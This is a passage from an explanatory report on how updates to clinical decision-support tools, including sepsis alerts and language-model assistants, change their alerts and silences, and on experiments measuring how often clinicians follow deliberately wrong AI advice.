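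How an update is installed also affects whether staff know about it. The FDA gives the example of an update that installs itself while the device is not in use. The night shift might then work with one version and the day shift with another, with no staff member involved in the change. If a hospital technician installs the update by hand, at least one person on site knows the date, and the hospital can time its announcement accordingly.

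A maker's notice also cannot cover decisions that the hospital makes itself. If a hospital committee lowers the threshold of a sepsis alert, the maker may never know. The committee then has to tell ward staff, or nurses may take the extra false alarms as a sign that the model has got worse.

### Tools outside the FDA's channel

Some decision support is not a medical device under US law, so there is no FDA-authorized plan to describe its updates. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that Congress excluded certain software that displays a patient's medical information or gives recommendations to a health professional. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation. For example, a drug-interaction warning that shows its rule and source might qualify.

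Letting doctors read the basis for a warning offers some protection after an update, because those who read it can see the current rule. But a doctor who has seen the same warning many times is unlikely to read its basis again. If someone has changed the kidney-function level at which the warning appears, the doctor may notice only that it comes up more often.

When a hospital builds its own model, there is no outside vendor to write release notes. The data scientists who retrain the model have to announce the change themselves or hand the job to someone who works with the clinical staff. They have an advantage over a vendor because they can run both versions on data from the hospital's recent patients and find out which wards will see the most changes in the model's output. Whether they do so depends on local policy. A hospital may treat retraining as routine maintenance, which would make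 an announcement less likely.

### A reminder that stopped appearing

A tool's output can also change even when no one meant to change the tool. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), Adam Wright and colleagues described several such cases at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

One case involved amiodarone, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms that can damage the thyroid gland. A rule in the hospital's record system reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for a long time and had not been tested recently. The rule identified these patients by an internal code for amiodarone. When the code changed in another system, nobody updated the rule, so it kept searching for the old code.

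The number of reminders fell slowly as patients whose records still had the old code for amiodarone stopped taking the drug or moved to the new code. Until then, these patients continued to trigger reminders, but patients who started the drug later did not. Doctors saw no error message, and when a reminder failed to appear, it looked as though the patient did not need a test. The fault was discovered during a demonstration of the system, when the reminder did not appear for a test patient who should have triggered it.

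This kind of failure makes omission errors more likely. A doctor who relied on the reminder could have missed a test that was due, while one who kept a separate list of patients on amiodarone would have been safer. The people who changed the code could not have warned clinicians at the time, because they did not know they had changed the alert.

In the other cases, an accidental edit to a rule stopped an alert about lead screening for children, an upgrade to the record software set off many false alerts, and a fault in an outside drug-classification system made an alert suggest drugs such as aspirin for patients who were already taking one. Wright and colleagues also ran a preliminary survey of chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and two-thirds had one at least every year.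 People who had seen a malfunction may have been more likely to reply, so these figures could overstate how common the problem is.

Hospitals can catch some of these faults by tracking how often each alert appears. A sudden jump after an upgrade would be obvious on a weekly chart. A slow decline like the one in the amiodarone reminders is harder to interpret, because doctors might be prescribing the drug less. Running test patients through the rules after every change to a drug code would be a more direct check.

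### When a language model changes underneath an assistant

A company may build a language-model assistant on a general model from a different developer, and that developer can release a new version on its own schedule. This adds a step to notification, because the developer has to tell the company about the new version before the company can tell the hospital.

The device maker may not receive advance notice of a change either. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognizes in its discussion paper that a device may change because an outside developer updates the underlying model. The agency sought comments on how device makers should detect and evaluate such changes, which suggests that they can't always count on being told beforehand.

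The FDA has not settled on an approach. The options it is considering range from having makers document a change in their own quality systems to requiring FDA authorization before the change is made. Change control plans are one possible mechanism. The FDA (2026) accepted comments until October 19. RAPS's *GenAI*, an article from a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

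These rules would cover only assistants that count as medical devices. The Congressional Research Service wrote in June 2026 that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device based on generative AI. A doctor who asks a general chatbot a clinical question is using a product whose updates have no particular connection to the hospital. The vendor may announce a new version publicly, but the announcement is unlikely to explain how the chatbot's advice on chest pain, for example, has changed.

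A hospital that provides an assistant can reduce uncertainty about changes by asking in its contract for advance notice and a fixed version of the underlying model. This would let the hospital test a replacement before staff use it. If the developer eventually withdraws the old version, fixing the version only postpones the change.

The hospital can also test for unannounced changes by giving the assistant the same set of invented cases every week. Because the assistant's answers can vary between runs, the hospital first needs to know how much they normally vary. Suppose the leading diagnosis usually differs from the previous week's in about 3 of 100 cases. If it differs in 15 one week, the hospital has good reason to ask the vendor what happened. A small change, or one that affects only conditions missing from the test set, could still go unnoticed.

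### Update cards

One proposed remedy is an "update card", a short standard summary that comes with each new version. It adapts the model card, which describes a model's purpose, data and performance, but would focus on what changed between versions. The example below is invented and uses the figures from the compatibility table in the previous section.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version and date | Version 4 replaces version 3 on March 2 |
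| What changed | Retrained on newer patients; same inputs and same threshold |
| Overall accuracy | 85%, up from 80% |
| Changed recommendations | 210 of 1,000 test patients |
| New errors | 80 patients for whom version 3 was right |
| Corrected errors | 130 patients for whom version 3 was wrong |
| Patients most affected | Most new errors are in patients over 80 |
| Contact | Name and number of the person responsible at this hospital |

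The rows on new errors and the patients most affected are the most useful, because they show where clinicians' old habits may now lead to mistakes. They are also the hardest to fill in, because the comparison needs known outcomes and enough patients in each group to distinguish real differences from chance. The maker's test data may not reflect the patients at a particular hospital.

Frequent updates are a serious problem for this approach. A doctor who uses eight tools would receive 32 cards a year if each tool were updated every three months, and 96 if each were updated monthly. Many doctors would stop reading the cards and might miss an important one. If a tool updates continuously, a card could be out of date before anyone opens it.

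Hospitals could send cards only for larger updates, and a sensible rule would set limits for important groups as well as for all patients together. If the only limit were 5% of all recommendations flipped, an update could affect one group heavily without triggering a card. For example, if patients without blood tests make up a tenth of the total, an update could flip 30% of their recommendations and none of anyone else's, and the overall rate would be only 3%.

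Small updates also add up. If each of five updates flips 3% of recommendations, none would reach a 5% limit, but together they could change the advice for as many as 15% of patients. The cards should compare the current version with both the previous version and the one that staff last learned about. A doctor returning from a year's leave would otherwise have to piece the changes together from several cards.

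Even a clear update card may not explain why a particular patient's recommendation has changed. Hatherley considers updated reporting about a model one of several possible responses to update opacity, and cautions that each has significant limitations or risks. No published trial seems to have tested whether clinicians who receive update cards make better decisions. For a major update, a hospital could show the old and new recommendations side by side for a few weeks, but only in cases where they differ. Doctors would then learn of the change when it affects a patient's recommendation, although they would still have to decide which version to trust.

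## What a clinician needs to know to read an updated tool

A notice about an update helps only if the clinician can work out what it means for the patient in front of them. For that, they need to know:

- which patients the tool is meant for and what data it needs
- which version is running and when it started
- what an alert means, and what it means when no alert appears
- how well the tool performs at this hospital
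- which groups of patients it serves poorly
- where to report a doubt about its output

An update can change any of these, though it rarely changes the last. Its effect on alerts and silences is the easiest to show with numbers.

### What an alert and a silence mean

A hypothetical hospital tool monitors 2,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. Its maker replaces version 1 with version 2, which raises fewer alerts.

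| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 60% |
| Specificity | 90% | 97% |
| Ill patients who trigger an alert | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Well patients who trigger an alert | 190 of 1,900 | 57 of 1,900 |
| Alerts that are right | 80 of 270 (30%) | 60 of 117 (51%) |
| Patients without an alert who are ill | 20 of 1,730 (1.2%) | 40 of 1,883 (2.1%) |

About half of the tool's alerts are now correct, up from less than a third, so a nurse who had learned to finish other tasks before checking a flagged patient should go sooner. The tool also misses twice as many ill patients as before, so clinicians should be less reassured when it gives no alert.

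Staff would notice within days that there were fewer alerts, but they probably wouldn't notice the extra missed patients. Of every 100 patients without an alert, about two are ill instead of about one, a difference nobody could detect from memory. Version 2 produces 133 fewer false alarms and misses 20 more ill patients. Whether it is an improvement depends on how dangerous a missed case is and how many of those patients staff would spot without the tool.

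The percentages in the last two rows apply to a patient with an average risk, which here is 5%. A doctor who already suspects illness can combine that suspicion with the tool's output by multiplying odds:

odds after an alert = odds before × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

odds after a silence = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity

An alert multiplies the odds of illness by 8 under version 1 and by 20 under version 2. The absence of an alert multiplies them by 0.22 under version 1 and by 0.41 under version 2. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being ill (odds of 0.25). If the tool does not alert, the risk falls to about 5% under version 1 but only to about 9% under version 2. A doctor who sends such patients home would take nearly twice the risk after the update. The calculation assumes that the doctor's suspicion rests on something the tool does not use, such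 as how the patient looks. If the doctor and the tool both rely on the same low blood pressure, the doctor is counting it twice.

### A real change of version

Epic Systems, which makes health record software, released a second version of its sepsis alert in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes version 1 as a regression model with fixed weights and version 2 as a collection of decision trees that hospitals train on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on about 227,000 hospital visits at four US health systems that had switched to version 2.

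At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was 7% to 14% for version 1, depending on the health system, and 13% to 26% for version 2. An alert from version 2 is therefore more likely to be right, although most are still false. These figures count each hospital visit once, but the tool calculates a new score every 15 minutes. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the positive predictive value of version 2 was 14.5% when counted by hospital stay and about 4% when counted by prediction. A nurse who hears that "one alert in seven is right" needs to know that this is the chance of sepsis at some point in the stay. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis followed a high score within four hours 2% to 4% of the time.

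If data are missing, a clinician may not be able to rely on the absence of an alert. On Epic's recommendation, Wong and colleagues discarded version 2's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because those scores vary too much. Version 1 had no such restriction. Depending on the health system, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it during that period. A nurse used to version 1 might take the absence of an alert in the first hour as reassurance before the tool has made a reliable assessment.

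Using a tool for the wrong patients can be just as misleading. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels et al., 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return after a patient has completed treatment. One group used it to guide the choice of initial treatment, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. If an update changes which patients a tool is intended for, a use that was correct before can become wrong.

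A doctor who knows a tool's version and its start date can tell which of their own experiences with the tool still apply, and which published evidence does. *From Algorithm to Bedside* mentions an AUROC of 0.63 for the Epic alert at one academic center. That result is for version 1, and Wong and colleagues measured 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2 and that more than 100 organizations still had version 1, so a doctor who changes jobs could easily go from version 2 back to version 1.

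Even when hospitals use the same version, clinicians need to interpret its scores for their own hospital. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan would need an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare would need 37. With those thresholds, a patient with a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. The thresholds differ partly because the hospitals trained version 2 separately and partly because their patients differ.

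The patients a tool serves poorly may share a clinical feature rather than a demographic one. Wong and colleagues saw no sign that version 2 was markedly worse for patients of a particular age, sex, race or ethnicity, but it did perform worse at hospitals where more of the sepsis began after admission. This suggests that it is better at finding infections patients already have when they arrive. A comparison between hospitals is only indirect evidence about individual patients, but it would still be a reason to look more closely at a patient who worsens a week after surgery without setting off an alert.

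Clinicians also need somewhere to report results they doubt, because one odd result rarely proves anything, but five from five wards might. A useful report gives the time, the tool's version, its output and what the clinician expected. While waiting for an answer, the clinician should treat the patient based on the other evidence.

### What clinicians say they want to know

Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight clinicians from Dutch specialist and academic hospitals and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. They showed the participants three ways of documenting a model: a model card; TRIPOD-AI, a reporting checklist for research papers; and "Model Facts", a short summary inspired by drug fact boxes.

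The clinicians most wanted to compare their patient with the people in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients they covered, and which groups the developers had left out, such as pregnant women. They found the AUROC hard to use. One pointed out that a model with an AUROC of 0.88 can still have the wrong balance of sensitivity and specificity for the question at hand. They were more familiar with false positives and false negatives, which is a reason to present an update in counts like those in the table above.

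Participants disagreed about warnings. Some of the AI experts wanted the software to withhold predictions for patients outside its intended group, or at least to show a pop-up. Some clinicians preferred to judge for themselves, since a fit 72-year-old may resemble a younger patient, and several expected colleagues to ignore pop-ups. Participants agreed more about layout. They wanted a short summary inside the software they already use, with further detail for anyone who looks for it. They liked the first page of Model Facts best and the model card least, but missed the TRIPOD-AI document's information about training data.

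Some of the information clinicians asked for would help less than the rest. Some clinicians took a large training set as a sign of a reliable model. This could mislead them after an update because, as Hatherley notes, adding training data can sometimes make a model less accurate.

None of the four themes from the interviews concerned versions or updates. This is weak evidence that clinicians don't care about them, since it may reflect the questions, which used documents about a single model. The sample was also small and probably keener on AI than most, since only 8 of the 26 clinicians invited took part. The interviews give a good idea of what clinicians will ignore, but it would be a mistake to design update notices from them alone.

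### How responses to alerts change the data

The local figures that clinicians ask for about a tool depend partly on how clinicians treat the patients it flags. In the example above, version 1 correctly flagged 80 ill patients. Suppose that prompt treatment prevents 20 of them from deteriorating, and that the hospital counts an alert as correct only if the patient deteriorates. Those 20 alerts would then count as false alarms. The tool's recorded positive predictive value would be 22% (60 of 270 alerts) instead of 30%, and its recorded sensitivity would be 75% instead of 80%.

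Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) pointed out in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that the better a model and the treatment it prompts work, the faster the model seems to decay. This apparent decay can be large. In simulations by Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, a rise of 16 percentage points in the chance of treatment made an unchanged model's measured sensitivity about 40% too low and its measured positive predictive value about 65% too low, in relative terms.

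They also showed that the figures for silences do not have this problem, provided that the tool affects care only through its alerts. In the example, 20 of the 1,730 patients without an alert are ill whether or not treatment helps the patients with alerts. A hospital can therefore measure whether silences have become less safe more easily than whether alerts have become more accurate.

Retraining can turn the distortion into a real fault in the model. Suppose a patient's results trigger an alert, and the patient recovers after a doctor treats them. The new training data then records a patient with those results who did not deteriorate. With enough such records, the retrained model gives lower scores to later patients with similar results, and they may get no alert.

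St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto examined this risk in CHARTwatch, a tool that has predicted deterioration on its medical wards since October 2020. According to Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024), unexpected deaths on the general medicine ward fell by 26% after the tool was introduced, so it may well be changing the outcomes it is supposed to predict. In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians described 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. Their agreement was associated with what they did next, which means that the records most open to distortion come disproportionately from cases where the clinician found the alert convincing.

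The researchers then simulated retraining under various assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient. In the simulation closest to what they had observed, that chance was 10%. Each retraining lowered CHARTwatch's AUROC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. Removing from the new training data every patient who had an alert and did not deteriorate reduced the problem, but it also removed the genuine false alarms from which a model could learn to raise fewer.

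Other simulations have produced bigger losses. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports a study in which a model that predicts death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, and 8% to 15% after the hospital began using a separate model for kidney injury. These figures and the Toronto ones use different measures, and all depend on assumptions about how often clinicians act and succeed. The Toronto assumptions have the advantage of having been checked against real alerts.

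Clinicians' actions can also make a tool look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, it can help the patient meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. They thought the effect was probably small in their study, because sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier ones and the hospitals had already been using alerts from version 1.

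Hospitals cannot easily separate a tool's accuracy from the effects of treatment. A hospital could hide the output for randomly chosen patients, but those patients might lose a useful warning. It could add treatment as an input, but doctors mostly treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn to associate treatment with higher risk. Ansari and colleagues propose a statistical correction that estimates what would have happened without treatment. The correction works for one yes-or-no prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes. It also assumes that the hospital has measured everything relevant, which nobody can fully test.

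Clinicians can help by noting whether an alert prompted their decision. The 2023 simulation study recommended tracking this because most of the proposed remedies depend on it. Clinicians should also know that a drop in the alerts' reported accuracy may mean that the alerts are working.

### When old and new outputs disagree

The knowledge described so far is about groups of patients. A doctor who has it may still not know why the tool has changed its answer for one kind of patient, which is why Hatherley worries about update opacity.

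His argument begins with a problem that exists even without an update. A specialist favors one treatment, the tool recommends another, and the specialist can't question the tool as they would a colleague. It is unclear how much the disagreement should change the specialist's confidence. Philosophers call this the reconciliation problem. An update adds a second conflict when matching patients get different diagnoses before and after it. The doctor then has to weigh the new diagnosis against both their own judgment and one they had already accepted from the same tool.

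Hatherley argues that an update does not guarantee a better answer in every case, though it is tempting to trust the newest version, especially when tired. In the earlier example of an update with 210 flips, the new version was right in 130 of them, or 62%. A doctor who knows nothing else is still more likely to be right by following the new version. But it is wrong in more than a third of the disagreements, and it could be wrong in most of them for a group where the new errors are concentrated. This is why the list of things to know includes the groups for whom a tool performs poorly.

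A more careful answer is to defer to whichever source is more reliable. Hatherley considers this for a doctor and a tool, and objects that which is more reliable can depend on how they are compared. A tool might outperform doctors across a country but do worse than them at one hospital or for one disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons. The same problem arises when comparing two versions of a tool.

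Guidelines for diabetes and cancer also change often, and many doctors don't know the reasons. Colleagues change their minds without announcing it. Critics could therefore say that objecting to unexplained changes in software is a double standard. Hatherley answers that such changes cause trouble elsewhere too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shifting advice on protective equipment left health workers confused and distrustful. He thinks the problem is worse with software because a colleague can explain why their advice has changed, and people's judgments are less likely to swing after a small change in what they know. He adds that software users are prone to automation bias and that one model can affect far more decisions than one doctor.

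This reply works better against the comparison with colleagues than the one with guidelines. A guideline can't answer questions either, and it may reach more patients than any single tool. The more important difference is that a guideline is written down, so a doctor can read the old and new texts and work out what each recommends for a given patient. A doctor can do the same with an edited rule or a new threshold, so update opacity is mainly a problem with retrained and replaced models. A doctor can ask a language-model assistant why its advice has changed, and the explanation may be fluent, but the new model has no record of how the old one reached its answer.

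Explanations that compare versions of a tool might help, but most existing methods explain only one version. For example, a heat map on an X-ray may show which areas influenced the current version, but not what has changed since the last one. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) makes the same observation about explanation research generally, and tests whether showing people examples of a system's behavior before and after an update helps them judge if it has improved.

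Two versions of a simple model can be compared exactly. *ReasonX* (2026) presents a method that can search for changes to a case that would alter the result under two decision trees, such as trees trained at different times. In its worked example, a case has two inputs, both equal to 2. Raising the second to 3 is enough to change the first tree's answer, but it has to reach 4 to change both trees' answers. If that input were a laboratory value, a doctor would know exactly how the boundary had moved.

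With more complex models, such explanations are approximations. Hatherley warns that they may give a plausible reason for the change instead of the real one. He cites research in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. A comparison also gives a busy doctor one more thing to read. He suggests that, until better methods exist, hospitals may often do best with models simple enough to understand, even if they are slightly less accurate. He acknowledges that experiments are needed to find out whether that would help patients.

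### What the hospital can know on a clinician's behalf

No nurse can keep all of this in mind for every tool. The hospital's informatics team, which runs and monitors its clinical software, can keep track of much of it.

| | What the person at the bedside needs | What the informatics team can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and inputs | Whether this patient fits and whether a needed result is missing | Full criteria and definitions of each input |
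| Version | Number and start date, shown beside the output | Complete history and, if possible, a working copy of the old version |
| Alerts and silences | How often each is right, in counts | Results at other thresholds and over other periods |
| Local performance | Whether the figures come from this hospital | Test data and any correction for treatment prompted by alerts |
| Weak groups | The few groups that need extra checking | Results for every group, with sample sizes |
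| Doubts | One contact who answers during the shift | A log of reports, sorted by version |

The contents of the bedside column also vary by job. A nurse who answers sepsis alerts mainly needs to know how quickly to see the patient and what to check. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know how much the absence of an alert lowers the risk. A department head who helps choose the alert threshold needs to know the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms, which the nurse and doctor usually don't need.

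Some of the team's work takes longer than clinicians can wait. If a model predicts survival at 30 days, the team needs a month to check its newest predictions. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also tracking how well the model predicts survival at five days, as an early warning. In the weeks after an update, the team may have to tell the wards that local figures are not ready yet.

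The team also has to decide which changes to tell users about. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) proposes measuring a tool on several scales, adding up how much each measurement has changed since the tool was introduced, and telling users when the total passes a limit. In the two-version example, sensitivity changed by 0.20 and specificity by 0.07, for a total of 0.27. Like a limit for sending update cards, this limit can miss a change that affects only one group if the measurements cover all patients together. The paper gives the example of an imaginary stroke tool that becomes slightly more accurate overall after retraining but starts recommending transfer to a specialist center more often for some elderly patients.

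For that tool, they suggest a short banner on the triage screen with the date of the update and a warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed. One tap would open a comparison, and auditors would get a much fuller record. They then imagine what could happen without the banner. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who has not heard about it follows a recommendation to keep a patient under observation. The patient, who should have gone to the specialist center, deteriorates. The maker can show that the tool met its requirements throughout, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the tool arrived, but neither can show that the doctor knew what had changed.

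## How often clinicians follow wrong advice

The junior doctor in Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example is imaginary, but researchers have repeatedly and deliberately given real clinicians wrong advice and counted how many followed it. The tools in these experiments did not change versions, so the results are only indirect evidence about updates. They are still relevant because an update can introduce new errors, which clinicians will either catch or follow.

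The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Psychologists noticed that some pilots relied on cockpit automation instead of checking their instruments, and so acted on false warnings (commission errors) or missed problems the system had not reported (omission errors). Researchers who reviewed early clinical decision support then looked for the same errors in doctors and nurses.

The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose a doctor scores 80% with right advice and 20% with wrong advice. If the doctor would have scored 75% alone, wrong advice lowered the score by 55 points. If the doctor would have scored 25% alone, the cases were hard, and most of the gap comes from right advice helping.

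### Two early experiments with AI advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. A purported AI system suggested a rating for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right | Ratings correct when the suggestion was wrong |
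|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is close to what happens after a bad update, since unannounced errors followed a run of good advice. However, the comparison is between right and wrong suggestions, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. A rating in the wrong category also does not always change what happens to the patient.

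In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US hospital clinicians short written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with AI advice and some without. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without advice, they were right 73.0% of the time. Advice from a standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and advice from a model deliberately given a systematic bias lowered it by 11.3 points.

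A biased model reasonably approximates an update whose new errors fall mostly on one group of patients. Few participants would have been looking for such a pattern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds did not know AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

### Comparing wrong advice with good advice, or with none

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, and could consult conventional resources and prepared recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers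 had planted errors in three of the six.

Three physicians then scored the participants' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and in 76.1% with the flawed set.

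These averages may understate the effect of wrong advice on physicians who read it. The 73.3% presumably covers all six vignettes, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the physicians with flawed advice scored about 62% on the other three. Many participants may not have looked at the advice, since NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

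The 14-point gap combines any harm from having the tool with the benefit that the other group got from good advice. The size of each is unknown because nobody in the trial worked without advice. If the physicians would have scored 75% unaided, a tool with errors in half of its recommendations barely changed their scores. If they would have scored 85%, nearly the whole gap is harm.

Experiments that also test people without advice can separate the two. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 Swedish primary care doctors and medical students to diagnose 21 photographs of children's eardrums. The participants then saw the same photographs in a new order, with probability scores from a fictitious AI tool. The scores favored the correct diagnosis for 18 photographs and a wrong one for three.

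Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three photographs with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%. Participants initially gave 322 right answers for those three photographs, then changed 174 of them (54%) to wrong answers after seeing the advice. Another 44 answers changed from wrong to right despite the wrong advice, so people evidently change some answers on a second look for reasons unrelated to the tool.

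Three other experiments included answers given without advice. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose an antidepressant. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners diagnosed skin lesions, and in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, professionals and students read radiographic images. The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no advice.

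| Experiment | With right advice | With wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Eardrums (Hedman and colleagues) | +16 | −16 |
| Skin lesions (*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*) | +13 or +17, depending on the type of case | −24 |
| Radiographic images (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*) | +13 | −5 |
| Antidepressants (*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*) | +3 (not significant) | −6 |
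| Respiratory failure (Jabbour and colleagues; standard and biased models) | +3 | −11 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy in every experiment, but the loss ranged from 5 to 24 points. The tasks, participants and plausibility of the wrong answers all differed, so an average would mean little.

A clinician who agrees with a wrong tool has not necessarily followed it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on a language model listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only about half of them. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's diagnosis matched it in an adjusted 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see it and 38.8% of those where the doctor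 could not.

Most of the shared errors would probably have happened anyway, because doctors and language models get some of the same cases wrong. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance (P = 0.09), although a difference of that size would matter if it were real. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers works for the assistant's maker.

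Without such a comparison, a count of accepted errors is easy to misread. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, but some of them would presumably have made the same choice without the advice.

### Whether wrong advice from a person does the same harm

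Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that findings of this kind show the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor may also be swayed by a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter, which is not automation bias. If they are right, the trial by Qazi and colleagues measured how persuasive the planted errors were, and the result would have been similar if the same text had come from a consultant.

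To settle this, a trial needs to compare clinicians who get wrong advice labelled as coming from AI with a group who get the same advice, in the same words, labelled as coming from a person. It also needs a group who get no advice, to show how many errors people make on their own. If the wrong advice caused more errors under the AI label, the difference would be automation bias in the strict sense, whereas an equal increase under both labels would support Zwaan and colleagues.

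The closest existing experiment is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

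Radiologists rated the advice lower in quality when it carried the AI label, but the label made no significant difference to anyone's diagnoses. Both groups of doctors were much less accurate when the advice was wrong, whichever label it carried. This supports Zwaan and colleagues, although the experiment had no group without advice, and because each doctor saw only two cases with wrong advice, it could have missed a modest difference between the labels.

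Another experiment suggests that clinicians may even be more critical of AI than of their colleagues. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, simulated a screening program in which a radiologist reviewed the marks of a first reader, either another radiologist or a commercial AI tool. After the researchers adjusted for whether the first reader was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that reader was the AI. Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew that the first reader was an AI, and in 13.6% when they did not know.

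The doubled odds are less convincing than they look because the AI and the radiologists made different mistakes, and the AI's may have been easier to spot. For example, second readers removed 63% of the AI's false marks on large benign calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses. Gaube and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the wrong advice identical and changing only the label. The second readers had also read a summary of the tool's common failures, and one of the researchers works for its maker. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

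There is little evidence that clinicians are more easily misled by a machine than by a colleague. But an experiment with eight X-rays cannot reproduce the trust that builds up over months of working with a tool that is usually right. A better test would have participants work with both sources first, with each right equally often, and only then introduce the errors. Whether wrong advice comes from a machine or a colleague also matters less to a hospital than to a psychologist, because a faulty update can give the same wrong advice to every doctor on every shift.

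### Errors when a tool gives no warning

Most planted errors are wrong suggestions, but in some experiments the tool fails to point something out. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment of this kind by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues, published in July 2026. Ten readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers chose 60 cases for analysis, and the tool was wrong in 28.

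The tool had missed the cancer in 14 cases. In these cases, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone but 39% when they used the tool. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that the breast was healthy.

The tool's false marks did not have the same harmful effect. In the 14 normal cases where it marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Low scores on these marks may have reassured the readers. In one example in the article, the tool gave its false marks scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked that mammogram without the tool, and only two did so with it.

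Chen and colleagues also tracked the readers' eyes. When the tool missed a cancer, readers using it fixed their gaze on points in the image 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter. Those differences are statistically significant, but they seem too small to explain why detection nearly halved. Readers may often have seen the cancer and dismissed it because the tool had not marked it.

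Sossavi and colleagues' figures show the same pattern, but less strongly. For human and AI first readers combined, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) and found 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

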